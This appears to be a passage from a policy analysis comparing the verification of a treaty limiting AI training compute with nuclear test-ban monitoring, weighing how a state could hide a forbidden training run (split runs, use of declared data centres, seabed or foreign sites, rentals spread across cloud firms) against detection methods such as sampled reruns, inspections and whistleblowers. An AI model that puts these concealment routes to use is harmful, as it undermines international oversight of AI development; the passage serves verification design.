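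Commercial AI training is also moving towards the method a cheater would use, splitting a run across sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a lawful 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. The spread of split training would make traffic between sites look more ordinary, whereas the spread of ripple firing in mining made a single large charge look more unusual.

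### Hiding work in a declared data centre

A state could also train a forbidden model inside a declared data centre, much as a tester might set off a nuclear device during a large mine blast. In both cases, a lawful activity produces most of the signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state controlling its data centres might make training a model harder to distinguish from running one for users.

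Seismologists cannot reliably predict a mine's seismic signal from the amount of explosive it uses, but inspectors could calculate the most work a data centre's chips could have done in a given period. They could then subtract the work the state can prove the chips did, and the remainder would be the largest training run that could be hidden there.

Epoch AI put the largest data centres of late 2025 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, such a site can perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 90 per cent of that capacity. They would have to account for 99 per cent to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99.9 per cent for MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

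Monitors could check the declared work by rerunning random samples of it. If the state has misdeclared 1 per cent of the work, about 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one misdeclared piece, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This holds only if the samples come from everything the chips did, not just from records the state chose to keep. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system uses network taps, which copy data as it passes through a cable.

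A declared building could also contain undeclared chips. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the design of nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues suggest adapting this practice to data centres, where it could reveal hidden rooms.

### Building and powering a hidden site

Excavating a cavity corresponds to building a data centre and supplying it with power. The amount of rock a cheater must remove depends on the yield and the depth, and removing less sacrifices some of the muffling. A data centre can go into an existing building, and the space it needs shrinks as chips improve. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (August 2026) reported that Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, was training a 535-billion-parameter model on eleven racks of Nvidia chips. The run was due to take about three months and use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's limit. Construction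 is therefore a good clue to very large runs, but a poor one to runs near the strictest limits.

A finished test cavity needs little upkeep, but chips need power and repairs for as long as they train. A monitor who missed the construction would therefore have a second chance to detect the site during training. Whether construction or operation is easier to detect depends on the site, as a study of underwater data centres shows. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed.

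They found that supplying 150 to 200 MW by cable was feasible and that cooling was easy, but that maintenance was a severe problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and nobody could reach into a sealed pod to reseat a cable. The state would therefore need a lot of spare equipment. It would also need more than 600 pods to use 150 MW if each drew 240 kW, as did the one Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020.

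Once the pods were running, their heat would probably be undetectable from above except in calm, shallow water. Building them would be much harder to hide. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

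### Leaks by staff and through released models

Radioactive gas, such as xenon, can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The closest equivalent in AI is inside information, such as a worker's testimony, internal documents or the model itself. Both can leak out long after the event. But inside information is harder to verify than xenon, which decays at a known rate and can be measured by any competent laboratory. Witnesses may be mistaken or lying and documents may be forged, so monitors would want details they can check, such as an address or a chip's serial number.

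Splitting a run makes leaks more likely because more people have to install and repair the equipment. Suppose the plan with 4,706 clusters needs one informed person at each cluster, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a project of 200 people. The state could reduce that risk by not telling most of them what the chips were doing. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private cheaters but not against states, because foreign programmes cannot easily reach a state's workers. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training.

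A released model could also reveal a hidden project if it was much better than the state's declared computing power could explain. This evidence would be weaker than xenon from a nuclear test, because better algorithms or data might explain the result equally well. It would also come only after the state had the model.

### Computing abroad

A state could train its model in another country, perhaps one outside the agreement. Like a nuclear test in space or at sea, this would distance the violation from the state responsible. Monitors might find the training run without learning who ordered it, as may have happened with the 1979 flash.

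However, renting chips abroad would be harder to notice than launching a rocket, because states track launches and companies rent foreign chips every day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares one version of the scheme to money laundering, in which criminals break a large payment into sums too small to report. A cheater could divide a training run among several cloud companies. To detect this, monitors would need to identify the real customer behind each rental and add up that customer's rentals across companies. Unlike a test site in space, a foreign data centre has an owner with billing records and a government that might share them.

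The state would also depend on a site it might not be able to protect. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Iran's state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military operations.

### No counterpart to an earthquake

Hiding a test in an earthquake has no close counterpart in AI training. The scheme needs a natural event that briefly swamps the monitors' instruments, and a tester would have at most about 100 seconds to use it. No natural event hides a data centre's power use for the weeks or months that training takes. A surge in ordinary computing might hide some of that power use, but people cause such surges and can plan them, so using one would be closer to mine masking.

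### Where the comparison breaks down

Seismologists can recognise an explosion from thousands of kilometres away because the basic pattern of its waves follows from physics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has nothing comparable for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This objection doesn't rule out counting chips or measuring power, which are also physical measurements, but it is serious when monitors have to identify what they have found. No signal detectable from a distance distinguishes a data centre training a forbidden model from a lawful one, so there is no equivalent of the P/S ratio. Monitors would need access to the site or information from someone who had been inside.

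The length of a training run partly makes up for this. Monitors might discover a run in time to stop it, whereas a nuclear test is over before its first waves reach a station. If the risk of discovery were 5 per cent a month, it would reach about 16 per cent over 100 days and 71 per cent over two years. A cheater therefore has to choose between using more chips to finish sooner and accepting the greater risk of discovery that comes with a longer run. A run split across several sites could be harder to stop, because Google's newer version of DiLoCo keeps training when sites drop out. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to suspected sites instead of visiting them one at a time.

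Unlike a limit on yield, a limit on computing also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Rahman uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If an agreement slowed progress to 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes for MIRI's draft, the same drop would take about 11 years. Monitors who kept the same detection threshold would miss increasingly dangerous runs.

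Monitors of AI training would also face a much larger background of lawful activity than nuclear-test monitors do. Civilian xenon confuses analysts, but it comes from a limited number of reactors and medical-isotope plants. There are about 20 million AI chips, and most have ordinary commercial uses. Finding an undeclared chip proves a violation only if the agreement required the state to declare it.

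Finally, an AI cheater may gain more from one success. A state can copy a finished model at once onto every chip it has, whereas after testing a weapon design it must still build the weapons, and developing a new type usually takes several tests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic", because some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality between rivals, while the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. The 2002 finding that hidden tests would do little to undermine a ban therefore can't simply be applied to AI.

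### Testing the cheater's plan

The analogy is most useful as a guide to method. In 1959, both sides of the American debate had to argue without Latter's theory because it was secret. AI researchers have been more open, and Rahman published the simulator and its code so critics can change the assumptions. The search for the cheapest plan also exposed a weakness in MIRI's draft. The draft limited only the computing speed of clusters, so older chips with plenty of memory could hold a larger model without exceeding the limit. Rahman proposed adding the memory cap described in the previous section, which would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half.

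Decoupling also shows why a plan needs experiments. Latter predicted a decoupling factor of 300, part of which came from the choice of rock, but tests measured about 72 at Sterling and 12 to 15 in Azgir's undersized cavity. In AI, Covenant-72B and Google's runs show how well split training works, at least with few sites or modest amounts of computing, but estimates of the chance of finding the sites come mostly from calculation. Clymer's image classifier was tested, but on data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

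In the missing experiment, one team would install a cluster at a real business while another searched for it using meter readings and inspections. At Rahman's prices, the hardware for a 16-chip cluster costs about $0.8 million, so such a trial would be far cheaper than a nuclear one. The searchers should not know how many clusters there are, if any, because the Kara Sea case showed that monitors who expect cheating can report it when none has occurred.

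Adversarial trials have begun for declared chips. Amodo's article describes a testbed, run by the start-up Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* acknowledges that the system is not ready for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it cannot check undeclared chips.

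Another lesson is that cost estimates should cover the whole operation. The Academy studies considered every step of a decoupled test, and Teague and colleagues did something similar for underwater data centres. Rahman's dollar figures cover only hardware. They leave out buildings, staff and the cost of buying billions of dollars' worth of chips without attracting attention, so a large split run would cost more than these figures.

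Monitors should also state a detection threshold together with its error. They could say how likely they are to find a run of a given size within a given time, and what they assume about the cheater. No search can show that a state has no hidden chips, and Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proving a negative among the difficulties of AI verification. Parshall's estimate is close to such a statement: 2,650 inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding part of a 10²⁶ run within two years. With Rahman's number of clusters, the same calculation gives 75 inspections a year. The cheater chooses the speed of the links, so monitors should plan for the higher figure until someone has tried a split run of that size.
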